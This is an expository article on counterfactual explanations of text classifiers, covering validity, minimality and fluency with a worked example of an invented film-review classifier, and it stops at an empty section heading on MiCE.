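# Counterfactual explanations of text classifiers: validity, minimality, fluency, and whether a small edit explains a prediction

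## What a counterfactual explanation of a text classifier is

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model's output describes how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output. For a text classifier, the explanation usually consists of an edited text and the label the model gives it. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, give the example of a sentiment classifier that labels "I liked the movie" positive and "I hated the movie" negative, so the verb evidently matters to the label. One can find such a pair by editing the text and running the model again, without access to its inner workings, which makes the method attractive for neural networks that nobody can read directly.

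The edited text is the counterfactual example. The counterfactual explanation is the statement that the classifier would have predicted a different label if the input had been this edited text, offered as a reason for the original prediction. Gilo and Markovitch (2022), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, draw this distinction and then use the two terms interchangeably, because the statement follows directly from the example. The example does show that the statement is true, but whether the statement also gives a reason for the original prediction is contested.

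### Labels, scores and the decision boundary

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" and "legitimate" or "positive" and "negative". In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost describe systems that do this automatically from the words and phrases in a document. Developers build these systems from texts that are already labeled. A text's gold label is the label a competent human reader would give it, and the model makes an error when its prediction differs from that label.

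Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. In the simplest kind, the linear classifier, every word has a fixed weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the words in the text plus a constant called the bias. For example, a small classifier of film reviews might have a bias of −0.2. In the review "The film is slow but the acting is superb", it might give "slow" a weight of −1.1, "acting" +0.1, "superb" +2.0 and the other words 0.

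−0.2 − 1.1 + 0.1 + 2.0 = +0.8

The classifier labels the review positive because the total is above 0. The decision boundary separates inputs that a model labels differently. Here it is where the total is exactly 0, and the review is 0.8 above it. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, illustrate the boundary with a woman denied a mortgage by a bank. She is on the wrong side of it and wants to know which small changes would put her on the other side.

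Four numbers can be explained without a special method, but even a linear model of text can have many thousands of weights, most of them irrelevant to any one document, as Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*. BERT-base, the neural network that McAleese and Keane set out to explain, has 110 million parameters in 12 layers.

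### Why p and not q?

The case for explaining by contrast comes largely from outside computer science. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that when people ask why an event happened, they usually want to know why P happened rather than Q. P is called the fact, and Q is the foil, an event that did not happen but that the questioner may have expected.

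Whether an answer to a why-question is good depends on the foil, the alternative that did not happen. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

A foil also reduces how much an explanation has to cover. Suppose a program sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies, and somebody asks why it labelled one picture "beetle" rather than "spider". It is enough to answer that the animal has six legs instead of eight. A full account of why the label is "beetle" would also have to mention wings, eyes and stingers, because bees and flies have six legs too. Miller takes this argument from the philosopher Peter Lipton. He also reports a dissent from Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold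 that some why-questions have no hidden foil and are simply requests for the chain of causes.

For a classifier that dispute hardly matters, because the list of labels supplies the foils. With two labels there is only one possible foil, but with more the questioner has to choose one, and the explanation depends on the choice. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) illustrates this with a question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is "the drawer" rather than "on the bed" because the pillow case is not in use, and deleting the word "not" would change the answer. It is "the drawer" rather than "in the laundry hamper" because the pillow case is clean, and the edit that matters is changing "clean" to "dirty". The contrast label is the label that an edit is meant to produce, the q in the question.

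Miller warns against confusing a foil, which is an outcome that did not occur, with a counterfactual in a theory of causation, which is a circumstance that did not hold. A counterfactual explanation of a text classifier needs both the contrast label, which is the outcome, and the edited text, which is the circumstance.

The main alternative is to highlight important words. A saliency map typically scores each part of the input by how steeply the output changes with it, while LIME fits a simple linear model around the one input and reports that model's weights. For the film review, a highlight would put "superb" first, at +2.0, then "slow", and then "acting" with a much lower score. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether replacing "superb" with "great" would have kept the review positive. Ross and colleagues object that highlights "leave the contrast case undetermined". Highlights can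 also miss words altogether. "Film" has a weight of 0 and would get no highlight, but replacing it with a word that has a strongly negative weight could change the label.

Ramon and colleagues combine the two approaches by deleting words from the top of the ranking until the label changes. For a linear model, ranking words by weight times value gives the smallest possible set of words to delete, according to the review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

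### From a refused loan to an edited sentence

Most later work starts from the definition that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted companies to be able to explain an automated decision to a person without disclosing the algorithm. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan. The explanation cites that income as the reason and adds, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

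A counterfactual explanation has a general form with two parts. The first is that the model returned score p because certain variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. The second is that if V had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and every other variable had stayed the same, the model would have returned score p′. Ideally the change is as small as possible, an idea rooted in the philosopher David Lewis's work on close possible worlds. The "because" in the first part implies that the explanation gives the reason for the score. Verma and colleagues are more cautious, and write that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer the "why" of a decision but offer suggestions for getting a different one.

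Finding the smallest change is an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, f(x) the model's prediction for it, y′ the contrast label and d a measure of distance. The task is then to find the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ f(x).

In words: of all the inputs that the model labels y′, take the one nearest to x. This is the version in Verma and colleagues' review and in most papers on text. Wachter and colleagues themselves used a form without the hard constraint, which suits models with a smooth numerical output:

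minimise over x′, and maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared term penalizes scores that miss the target, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to distance. The procedure solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

A poorly chosen distance measure gives absurd counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With an unscaled distance, the counterfactual for a student whose grade average was 2.7 had a grade average of 8.4. When they divided the change in each variable by how much that variable normally varies, the counterfactual average was 2.9. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0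 and once at 1, and keeping the closer result.

That remedy works for one variable with two values. A text consists entirely of such variables, each with tens of thousands of possible values, and an edit cannot move a fraction of the way from "superb" to "awful". With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the nine-word review has about 180,000 variants that differ in one word and about 14 billion that differ in two, without adding or deleting any words. Most of them are not sentences. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* that methods for numerical tables transfer badly to language because the space of edits is vast and discrete, and because the result has to be grammatical and fit its context. Searching the vectors of numbers by which neural networks represent text does not help either, because, as Gilo and Markovitch note, people cannot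 read those vectors.

One solution is to allow only deletions. Martens and Provost did this before Wachter and colleagues published their work, and Ramon and colleagues believe that Martens and Provost were the first to use counterfactual explanations for classification decisions of any kind. Their explanation is a set of words whose removal changes the label, where removing only some of those words would not. An edit is irreducible if, as here, undoing any part of it makes it fail.

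Deleting words tends to ruin the sentence, and deleting only one may not change the prediction. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives a real example from a set of film reviews, "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." The classifier still returns "positive" with a confidence of 1.0 whichever one of its seven words you remove. Examples in which changing one word flips the prediction, including the invented ones below, may therefore be tidier than real cases.

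### Three conditions on the edit

Papers on text mostly judge an edit by three conditions, and *iFlip* (2026) still treats them as the standard set:

- Validity: the model being explained gives the edited text the contrast label.
- Minimality: no valid edit is smaller.
- Fluency: the edited text is grammatical and reads naturally.

The flip rate is the share of edited texts that are valid. For minimality, researchers usually measure only proximity, which is how close the edited text is to the original under a chosen distance. Plausibility is related to fluency but distinct from it, and requires that the text describe something that could realistically occur in its domain. For example, "The acting is superb but the film is eleven years long" is fluent but not plausible.

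The optimisation problem includes two of the three conditions, with validity as the constraint and minimality as the objective. Fluency has to be added separately, as a limit on which x′ the search may consider. Gilo and Markovitch include it in the definition by requiring the edited text to belong to the same domain as the original, such as film reviews.

Terminology varies between papers. McAleese and Keane list validity, sparsity (few changed features) and plausibility. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for the requirement that the prediction changes. The word is more useful for the extent to which an explanation reflects what determines the model's output, which is harder to establish.

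The formula also doesn't specify who writes the edit. In the 66 studies surveyed by Wang and colleagues, the writers range from paid annotators to specially trained generators and prompted general-purpose language models. People are slow at this task. In one project the survey cites, changing and checking a single text took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. A language model can also be both the classifier and the editor. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests such self-generated counterfactuals, which a model writes to explain its own prediction.

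### The film review, edited

The invented classifier is small enough to check by hand. The original total is +0.8.

| Edit to "The film is slow but the acting is superb" | Weight of the new word | New total | Label | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb → great | +1.6 | +0.4 | positive | no flip |
| superb → good | +1.0 | −0.2 | negative | flips |
| superb → fine | +0.3 | −0.9 | negative | flips |
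| superb deleted | none | −1.2 | negative | flips, but the sentence is broken |
| film → movie | −0.9 | −0.1 | negative | flips, through an artefact |
| but → and, superb → awful | 0 and −2.2 | −3.4 | negative | flips, with two words changed |

Without "superb" the sentence totals −1.2, so the replacement word needs a weight above +1.2 to keep the review positive. "Great" has a high enough weight, but "good" does not. If distance means the number of words changed, "good", "fine", "movie" and the deletion tie for the smallest edit, so the optimisation problem has four solutions, one of which is not a grammatical sentence.

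The "movie" edit is different from the others. No reader would think the review less favourable because of that word, so the gold label stays the same and the classifier's new prediction is wrong. The word, which has a weight of −0.9, is an artefact, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is no reason for it. Perhaps the negative reviews came from a website whose users prefer "movie" to "film". The edit is also an adversarial example, a slightly changed input that makes a model err although the gold label is the same. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) observes that finding a counterfactual explanation and finding an adversarial example are the same optimisation problem.

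A person asked for a negative version of the review might write the last edit. It reads well and its gold label is plainly negative, but its score is far beyond the boundary. It is also not irreducible, because "but" and "and" both have a weight of 0, so restoring "but" leaves the total at −3.4. The change of conjunction only helps the reader.

Someone who saw only the change from "superb" to "good" could not tell that "great" would have left the label unchanged, or whether "movie" affects the label at all. Simulatability is how well a person who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. An edit can be valid, minimal and fluent without improving simulatability much.

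## Validity: which prediction has to change

The validity condition, f(x′) = y′, requires the contrast label from the explained model, and anyone who can run that model can check it. For a set of N texts, researchers report the flip rate, which McAleese and Keane compute as

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)].

The term after the sum sign is 1 if the original and edited texts get different labels and 0 if they get the same label.

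This formula is slightly weaker than the definition because it accepts any new label. That makes no difference when there are only two labels, but AG News, a collection of news articles that many of these experiments use, has four: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Suppose someone edits a sports report to get the label "Business" and the classifier returns "World". This counts as a flip under the formula, but the edit only bears on why the label was "Sports" rather than "World", when the question was why it was "Sports" rather than "Business".

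### A threshold for the new label

Gilo and Markovitch use a stricter definition. Let σ(x′, y′) be the probability that the model assigns to the contrast label for the edited text, and let τ be a threshold that the user chooses. The edit is valid if

f(x′) = y′ and σ(x′, y′) > τ.

The invented film-review classifier computes a total s, which the standard logistic function converts into a probability of 1/(1 + eˢ) for "negative". The original review's total of +0.8 gives a probability of 0.31.

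| Edit | Total | Probability of "negative" | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb → great | +0.4 | 0.40 | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| film → movie | −0.1 | 0.52 | valid | invalid | invalid |
| superb → good | −0.2 | 0.55 | valid | invalid | invalid |
| superb → fine | −0.9 | 0.71 | valid | valid | invalid |
| superb deleted | −1.2 | 0.77 | valid | valid | invalid |
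| but → and, superb → awful | −3.4 | 0.97 | valid | valid | valid |

A threshold of 0.6 excludes the two edits that barely cross the decision boundary. At 0.9 only the two-word edit passes, so a more confident prediction requires a larger edit. The threshold does not protect against artefacts, though. "Movie" fails at 0.6 only because its weight is small. If the weight were −2.0, the total would be −1.2 and the edit would pass as easily as the deletion does.

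Gilo and Markovitch set τ to 0.5 in their experiments. With two labels, this threshold has no effect, because the predicted label always has a probability above 0.5, barring an exact tie. The threshold matters with four labels, where the predicted label can have a probability of only 0.3.

Most edits land far from the boundary. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) found in *CEval*, a benchmark for methods that edit texts to change a classifier's label, that the classifier's probabilities for edited film reviews clustered near 0 and 1. Only MiCE, which Ross and colleagues built to look for very small edits, left many texts near the boundary, so a higher threshold would mainly disqualify MiCE's edits. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that their classifier is overconfident, in which case a probability of 0.97 overstates how likely the label is to be correct.

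Another measure of validity is how much the edit raises the contrast label's probability, σ(x′, y′) − σ(x, y′). On film reviews, MiCE flipped the prediction more often than an adversarial attack called GBDA, 99% of the time against 97%, but GBDA raised the probability more, by 0.96 on average against 0.91.

### The model's label and the gold label

So far, "the label" has meant the label predicted by the model being explained. Other authors call an edit valid if it changes another classifier's label or the gold label.

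Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in the iFlip paper, *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, require only the explained model's prediction to change. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, also require the gold label to change, which they consider the critical difference between a counterfactual and an adversarial example. Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, write that a valid counterfactual should "encode a different label from the original text", as if the label belonged to the text rather than to a model. They measured validity by how often an off-the-shelf classifier based on RoBERTa gave the edited texts the intended label.

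Changing "film" to "movie" is valid under iFlip's definition because it changes the invented classifier's label. Madsen and colleagues would not count it as a counterfactual, because the gold label stays positive. Validity under CREST's measure depends on whether the second classifier learned the same artefact, and one trained on another website's reviews probably didn't.

Changing "superb" to "good" is harder to judge. The invented classifier now returns "negative", but "The film is slow but the acting is good" is still faint praise, and most readers and most other classifiers would probably label it positive. The CEval paper opens with a similar case, a review that calls a film funny and well acted "but it feels long". The proposed positive version changes this to "yet feels a bit long". A reader might not change the review's label because of "a bit".

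The gold label can also change while the prediction stays the same. If the edited review reads "The film is slow and the superb acting cannot save it", and the new words all have a weight of 0, the total stays at +0.8. The classifier still returns "positive", although the review is now plainly negative. This text encodes a different label in Treviso and colleagues' sense, but it fails to explain the prediction because the prediction has not changed.

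The right criterion depends on what the edit is for. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, point out that an edit has to change the model's label to explain a prediction, but the gold label to serve as training data. The second use, counterfactual data augmentation, adds the edited texts and their new labels to the training set to make the next model more robust. A developer who added the "movie" sentence with the label "negative" would teach the next classifier the same artefact.

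Madsen and colleagues concede that their own requirement involves two aims that can conflict, because the gold label doesn't depend on the model but the search for an explanation should follow the model's behaviour. They advise caution when researchers cite both robustness and interpretability as motives for a method.

The criterion for explanation therefore has to be the explained model's label. A gold-label requirement would exclude the "movie" edit, which is arguably the most useful one in the table to a developer because it exposes a fault. Recording the gold label next to the prediction still makes sense, because readers need it to tell a fault from reasonable behaviour.

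### When another model does the judging

Gold labels are slow to collect because somebody has to read each text, so researchers often use a second classifier instead. The CREST experiments give an idea of how often two classifiers disagree. In one test, Treviso and colleagues discarded every edited film review that did not get the contrast label from their own classifier. The second classifier, RoBERTa, gave the contrast label to 86% of the remaining reviews when CREST could replace 30% of the words, and to 97% when it could replace half. RoBERTa labels 98% of the original reviews correctly, so its ordinary error rate accounts for little of the 14% disagreement in the first case.

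Wang, Nguyen and colleagues studied how the choice of judging model affects the measured flip rate. Five language models edited texts with two prompting methods, 15 models labelled the results, and 90 people labelled samples of 45 texts. For news articles edited by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a prompting method called FIZLE, the flip rate was 31% according to one judging model, 62% according to another, and 80% according to people. For film reviews, people found that 62% of Qwen's edits had reversed the sentiment, while seven judging models gave higher figures, between 84% and 88%. Because the models erred in both directions, no fixed correction would turn a model's figure into a human one. Even the best judging model was off by about 23 percentage points on average.

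A model's accuracy on ordinary texts was a poor predictor of how well its labels matched human labels. BERT and RoBERTa models with extra training on the dataset were generally the most accurate classifiers, but they often matched the human labels worst. Models that were unrelated to the editor and had no such training tended to match best.

The human labels are not a firm standard either. Agreement between annotators was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, annotators counted every edit as a success. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. Some edited texts hardly have a clear gold label, such as a baseball report edited to turn it into business news, in which the pitcher "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3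 quarters" and his team still beat the New York Mets.

*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the same language model to edit the text and to classify the result. With FIZLE as the editing method, Llama3-8B flipped its own label on 93.5% of the news articles, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B did so on only 21.5%. Since the editor and the classifier changed together, these figures can't show whether Llama writes more effective edits or just changes its label more readily. The paper's own method, FitCF, also takes its list of important words from a separate BERT classifier, so words that influenced BERT's prediction guide edits that must change another model's label.

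This problem disappears when the aim is to explain a model and that model judges the edits. One of the models used to judge Qwen's news edits was a BERT classifier, and the flip rate was 35% according to its predictions. If the aim is to explain that classifier, 35% is the correct figure, regardless of how many edits convinced human readers.

### What a valid edit proves

A valid edit proves that the model's prediction would change if the text were edited that way. Readers don't have to trust the edit's writer, because the test is the same for a person, a search program or a language model.

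The conditional applies only to that text. Replacing "superb" with "good" makes the nine-word review negative, but "good" does not make reviews negative in general. "The acting is good" scores −0.2 + 0.1 + 1.0 = +0.9, so it is classified as positive. When an edit changes several words, as the "awful" edit does, the flip doesn't show which of them mattered. Validity also gives no reason to prefer one valid edit over another. Without a threshold, five of the six edits in the table give true conditionals about the same prediction.

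### How often generated edits are valid

McAleese and Keane compared five methods on their BERT classifier, using 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, SST-2 and QNLI. SST-2 consists of short sentences from film reviews. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer.

Two of the methods are white-box methods, which use the classifier's gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each part of the input. HotFlip searches the whole vocabulary for the replacements with the largest estimated effect. CLOSS considers only words that a language model rates as plausible in the position being changed. The other three methods do not use the classifier's internals. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and counterfactuals. FIZLE prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-4-Turbo, and its guided variant first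 has the model list the important words.

| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| FIZLE, naive | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| FIZLE, guided | 0.85 | 0.26 |

McAleese and Keane conclude that white-box substitution produces valid edits effectively, while language models write more natural text that often fails to flip the label. This holds for CLOSS but only partly for HotFlip, which did worse than both versions of FIZLE on film reviews. They suggest that on QNLI it is hard to tell which words matter without the gradients. Another possible reason is that HotFlip and CLOSS keep searching until the label changes or they reach a limit, whereas FIZLE writes one edit and gets no feedback on whether it worked. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of access to gradients from the effect of repeated attempts.

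Human edits do not always flip the prediction either. CEval includes edits that crowdworkers and experts wrote to reverse the meaning of 488 film reviews, without access to the classifier. The experts' edits changed the BERT classifier's prediction in 84% of cases and the crowdworkers' in 81%. On SNLI, the figure for crowdworkers was 75%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures to the classifier, since a perfect one would have changed its prediction whenever the meaning really changed. MiCE and GBDA, which had access to the classifier, flipped 99% and 97% of the reviews, but they are unlikely to reverse meaning better than the experts. In one review that every method flipped, GBDA replaced "terrible" with "complicated" and changed "17 years ago" to "30 years ago". A flip rate above the human one may therefore partly measure how well a method finds the classifier's weaknesses.

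iFlip gives a language model the chance to try again. It works as follows:

1. The generator, a language model, receives the original text, its predicted label and the contrast label, and writes an edited text.
2. The explained model classifies the edited text. If it returns the contrast label, the procedure stops and keeps that text.
3. Otherwise the generator receives its failed attempt together with feedback, and writes a new version. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until an edit works or the rounds run out.

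The feedback can be the explained model's confidence in its current label, a list of the words that most influence the prediction, or the language model's own criticism of the failed attempt. A combined version uses all three.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested the loop with three generators against three baselines: FIZLE, a method that puts the important words into the prompt, and one that revises its edits by self-reflection without outside feedback. The explained model was again BERT. Averaged over all settings, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% in relative terms and lowered similarity to the original by 4.95%. The gain in flip rate is large partly because some baselines did very badly. For example, FIZLE with Qwen3-32B flipped the prediction for only 16% of the news articles. In a small user study, three participants preferred iFlip's edits.

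With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, the best baseline flipped the prediction for 92% of film reviews, and iFlip with combined feedback flipped it for all of them. On news articles the flip rate rose from 64% to 97.5%, but the edits changed the text more than the average suggests, with a similarity of 0.46 compared with 0.71 for FIZLE. On SNLI, when the generator could edit only the first sentence of the pair, the flip rate rose from 40% to 59%.

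Most of the improvement seems to come from retrying, and less from what the feedback contains. With the smallest generator, OLMo2-7B, and no feedback, the loop flipped the prediction for 74% of news articles, against 51% for the best baseline, and for 51% of SNLI pairs with an edited first sentence, against 41%. Feedback that named random words as important raised the rate on those SNLI pairs to 67%, higher than with any genuine kind of feedback. On news articles, random feedback reached 79%, and only one genuine kind did better, with 80%.

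Stopping the loop at the first valid edit also raised the flip rate, because later rounds sometimes undid the edit. Wang, Wang and Feldhus report that early stopping is the main reason iFlip's edits transfer to other classifiers, because it keeps the generator from fitting the text too closely to one model's decision boundary.

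## Minimality: what counts as the smallest edit

A text usually has many valid edits. Minimality is meant to narrow the choice by requiring that no valid edit be smaller than the chosen one. Researchers give two reasons for preferring small edits, one from the philosophy of counterfactual statements and one from the psychology of explanation. Neither shows that the best edit is the one that changes the fewest words.

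### Closest worlds

The philosophical reason for minimality comes from David Lewis's semantics for counterfactuals, which uses possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds most similar to the actual world among those where A happens. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a glass that would have broken if somebody had dropped it. This seems true only if we consider worlds where the floor is as hard and gravity as strong as in the actual world.

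Asher and colleagues apply the idea to classifiers by treating every possible input as a world and replacing similarity with a distance between inputs. Finding the closest world with a different prediction then means finding the nearest input with a different label, which is the optimisation problem that Wachter and colleagues posed. For their simplest distance, which counts the features that differ, Asher and colleagues have to assume that the features include everything causally relevant and are independent of each other. They write that both assumptions are false for typical learning algorithms. The second is false for text because the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it.

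Lewis also did not mean similarity as a count of differences. Suppose the dropped glass stays whole because of a tiny breach of the laws of physics. From then on, that world matches ours, where the glass is also whole, better than a world where it shatters. If similarity were the number of shared facts, the world with the unbroken glass would be closer to ours, and it would be false that the glass would have broken if dropped.

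Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, avoids this result by ranking the kinds of difference. Avoiding large, widespread violations of natural law matters most, followed by maximizing the region of space and time in which the facts match perfectly, and then by avoiding small violations of law. Approximate similarity of particular facts matters little or not at all. It is hard to see how this ranking could become a distance between two film reviews. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and attempts to use them to say when particular counterfactuals are true have attracted intense criticism.

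Lewis's theory also doesn't cover how to choose which counterfactual to state, only how to assess one that somebody has already stated. "Had the input been 'The film is slow but the acting is good', the prediction would have been negative" specifies the whole input, so there is only one text to check and no need to ask which is closest. The same is true of the version with "awful". Closeness matters for the shorter statement "if the review had called the acting good", which leaves the other eight words open, and a listener will assume they stay the same.

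### Few causes

The psychological reason for preferring small edits is that people keep their explanations short. Ross and colleagues cite research by Hilton and Miller showing that people select a few relevant causes of an event and rarely list the whole causal chain. Gilo and Markovitch add that people find minimally changed examples easier to use as explanations.

However, the number of words an edit changes can differ from the number of causes it identifies. Bad acting is a single cause, but the "awful" edit has to change two words to express it naturally. The "movie" edit changes only one word, and nobody would name that word as a reason to dislike the film.

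A better reason for small edits is that when an edit flips the prediction, the flip doesn't show which of several changes mattered. If an edit changes 40 words, many of the changes may have had no effect. This is a reason to remove those changes, but not to look for a different edit that changes fewer words.

### Three distances

Gilo and Markovitch measure the size of an edit in three ways. The most common is the word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words that one has to insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the original makes texts of different lengths comparable:

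word distance = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / number of words in the original.

Tree distance compares grammatical structure. A parser turns each sentence into a tree, with the sentence at the top, its phrases below and the individual words at the bottom. The distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turn one tree into the other, again divided by the number of words. For the table below, the nodes carry only grammatical categories such as "noun" or "adjective". Swapping one adjective for another therefore gives a distance of zero, while deleting "superb" removes two nodes, the adjective and the adjective phrase that contained it.

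Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, gives the original a vector u and the edited text a vector v. The distance depends on the angle between them:

embedding distance = (1 − cos(u, v)) / 2, where cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|).

Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first is 3 for every text about a film, and the second reflects how favourable the text is. The original gets 2 for favourability, and so does the "movie" version, because it means the same. "Great" gets 1.8, "good" 1, "fine" 0.5, the broken sentence −1 and "awful" −3. For "good", the cosine is (3·3 + 2·1) / (√13 · √10) = 0.965, so the distance is 0.018.

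| Edit | Label | Word distance | Tree distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb → great | positive | 0.11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| superb → good | negative | 0.11 | 0 | 0.018 |
| superb → fine | negative | 0.11 | 0 | 0.044 |
| superb deleted | negative | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.193 |
| film → movie | negative | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| but → and, superb → awful | negative | 0.22 | 0 | 0.402 |

Every one-word edit has a word distance of 1/9, or 0.11, so this measure cannot rank them. The tree distance can't rank the substitutions either, and it gives the "awful" edit a distance of zero even though that edit reverses the verdict on the acting. Only the embedding distance gives a single smallest valid edit, and that edit is "movie", the artefact. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. A distance based on meaning is smallest when the meaning stays the same, so minimising it favours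 edits that change the prediction for no good reason.

The choice of distance can also decide which method looks best. Gilo and Markovitch compared MiCE with their own method, TCE-Search. On Yelp business reviews of up to 256 words, MiCE's edits were closer to the originals by word distance (0.27 on average against 0.56), but farther by embedding distance (0.084 against 0.066) and tree distance (0.35 against 0.12). Amazon reviews of video games showed the same pattern. The comparison somewhat favours TCE-Search, since TCE-Search minimises whichever distance the user chooses, while MiCE always searches the same way.

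### Fewest words, irreducible, or nearest

"The smallest edit" can mean the edit that changes the fewest words, an irreducible edit, or the valid text that is nearest to the original under some chosen distance. If the distance is the number of changed words, the fewest-words edit is also the nearest one. Irreducibility is a weaker condition. Suppose that the word "dull" has a weight of −1.7 in the invented classifier, and that someone edits the review to read "The film is dull but the acting is great":

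−0.2 − 1.7 + 0.1 + 1.6 = −0.2

The label is now negative. Restoring "slow" brings the total to +0.4, and restoring "superb" brings it to +0.2, so both changes are necessary and the edit is irreducible. It still changes two words when replacing "superb" with "good" alone would have been enough.

Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. An edit with k changes has 2ᵏ − 2 partial versions, in which some changes remain and others are undone. Checking them all takes two runs of the classifier for a two-word edit and about a trillion for 40 changes. A faster test undoes one change at a time, which takes only 40 runs. This test is sufficient for a linear classifier, because the effects of the changes add up. A neural network's output may depend on combinations of words, so the test can miss a smaller edit that also works. Suppose an edit turns "bad and short" into "good and not boring".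 Removing "not" leaves "good and boring", and restoring "short" leaves "good and not short", and a classifier might label both negative. Undoing both changes gives "good and short", which may well be positive, in which case the edit was reducible even though neither change could be undone alone.

A one-word edit always changes the fewest words possible, since an edit has to change something. Proving the same of a two-word edit requires ruling out every one-word edit. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the nine-word review has about 380,000 one-word edits, counting insertions and deletions, which is few enough to check. A 230-word review has about nine million, and more than ten trillion edits that substitute two words, so the check is practical only for very small edits.

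Checking edits in order of size, up to some limit, can't reliably find the nearest text under an embedding distance, because a paraphrase may change every word and still have almost the same vector. Finding a closer valid edit shows that an edit is not the nearest, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. Researchers can measure an edit's excess distance, which is how much farther it is from the original than the nearest valid input, only when the inputs are simple enough to list in full.

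TCE-Search illustrates how much the result depends on the search. It starts with the closest text in the training data that already has the contrast label, and then looks for something closer. Each candidate t gets the score

(1 − w) · d(x, t) + w · h(t),

where d is the distance from the original and h measures how far the probability of the contrast label falls short of the threshold. The program always continues from the candidate with the lowest score. At first w is 1, so only crossing the decision boundary matters. The program then halves w in each pass, which gives distance more influence. In the experiments of Gilo and Markovitch, the average distance fell as they allowed more calls to the language models, until it levelled off. It also depended on which words the program could try. When they removed a list of words that are typical of each label, the average word distance rose from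 0.09 to 0.14 on short film-review sentences and from 0.27 to 0.46 on plot descriptions.

### Deleting evidence from documents

Minimality is much easier to check if deletion is the only permitted edit, as in Martens and Provost's document explanations, which must be irreducible. In the film review, deleting "superb" is enough to change the label, so that word alone is an explanation. Deleting both "superb" and "acting" also changes the label, but the pair is not an explanation because deleting "acting" is unnecessary.

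The same definition works for any data that record which items are present. *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts a person's gender from the films they have watched. The model classifies a user called Sam as male, and the explanation is that it would not do so if "Die Hard", "Taxi Driver" and "Mission Impossible" were missing from his list.

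The nine-word review has seven different words, which form only 127 possible sets of deletions, so a program can try them all and find the smallest that changes the prediction. The number of sets roughly doubles with each additional different word, so trying them all is impractical for long documents. Martens and Provost proposed SEDC, a best-first search that extends the most promising set of deletions first. They proved that SEDC always finds a set of the smallest possible size if the classifier is linear. This guarantee doesn't cover other classifiers, because the search stops when it reaches a limit. Ramon and colleagues warn that the result may then not even be irreducible.

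Deleting words in order of their importance scores has a similar weakness, because the procedure never checks whether earlier deletions were needed. Ramon and colleagues mention a finding by Fernandez and colleagues that a high importance weight is neither necessary nor sufficient for a word to belong to a counterfactual explanation.

Deletion makes minimality easier to check, but it can't show what would have happened if the reviewer had chosen a different word.

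### How MiCE looks for a small edit

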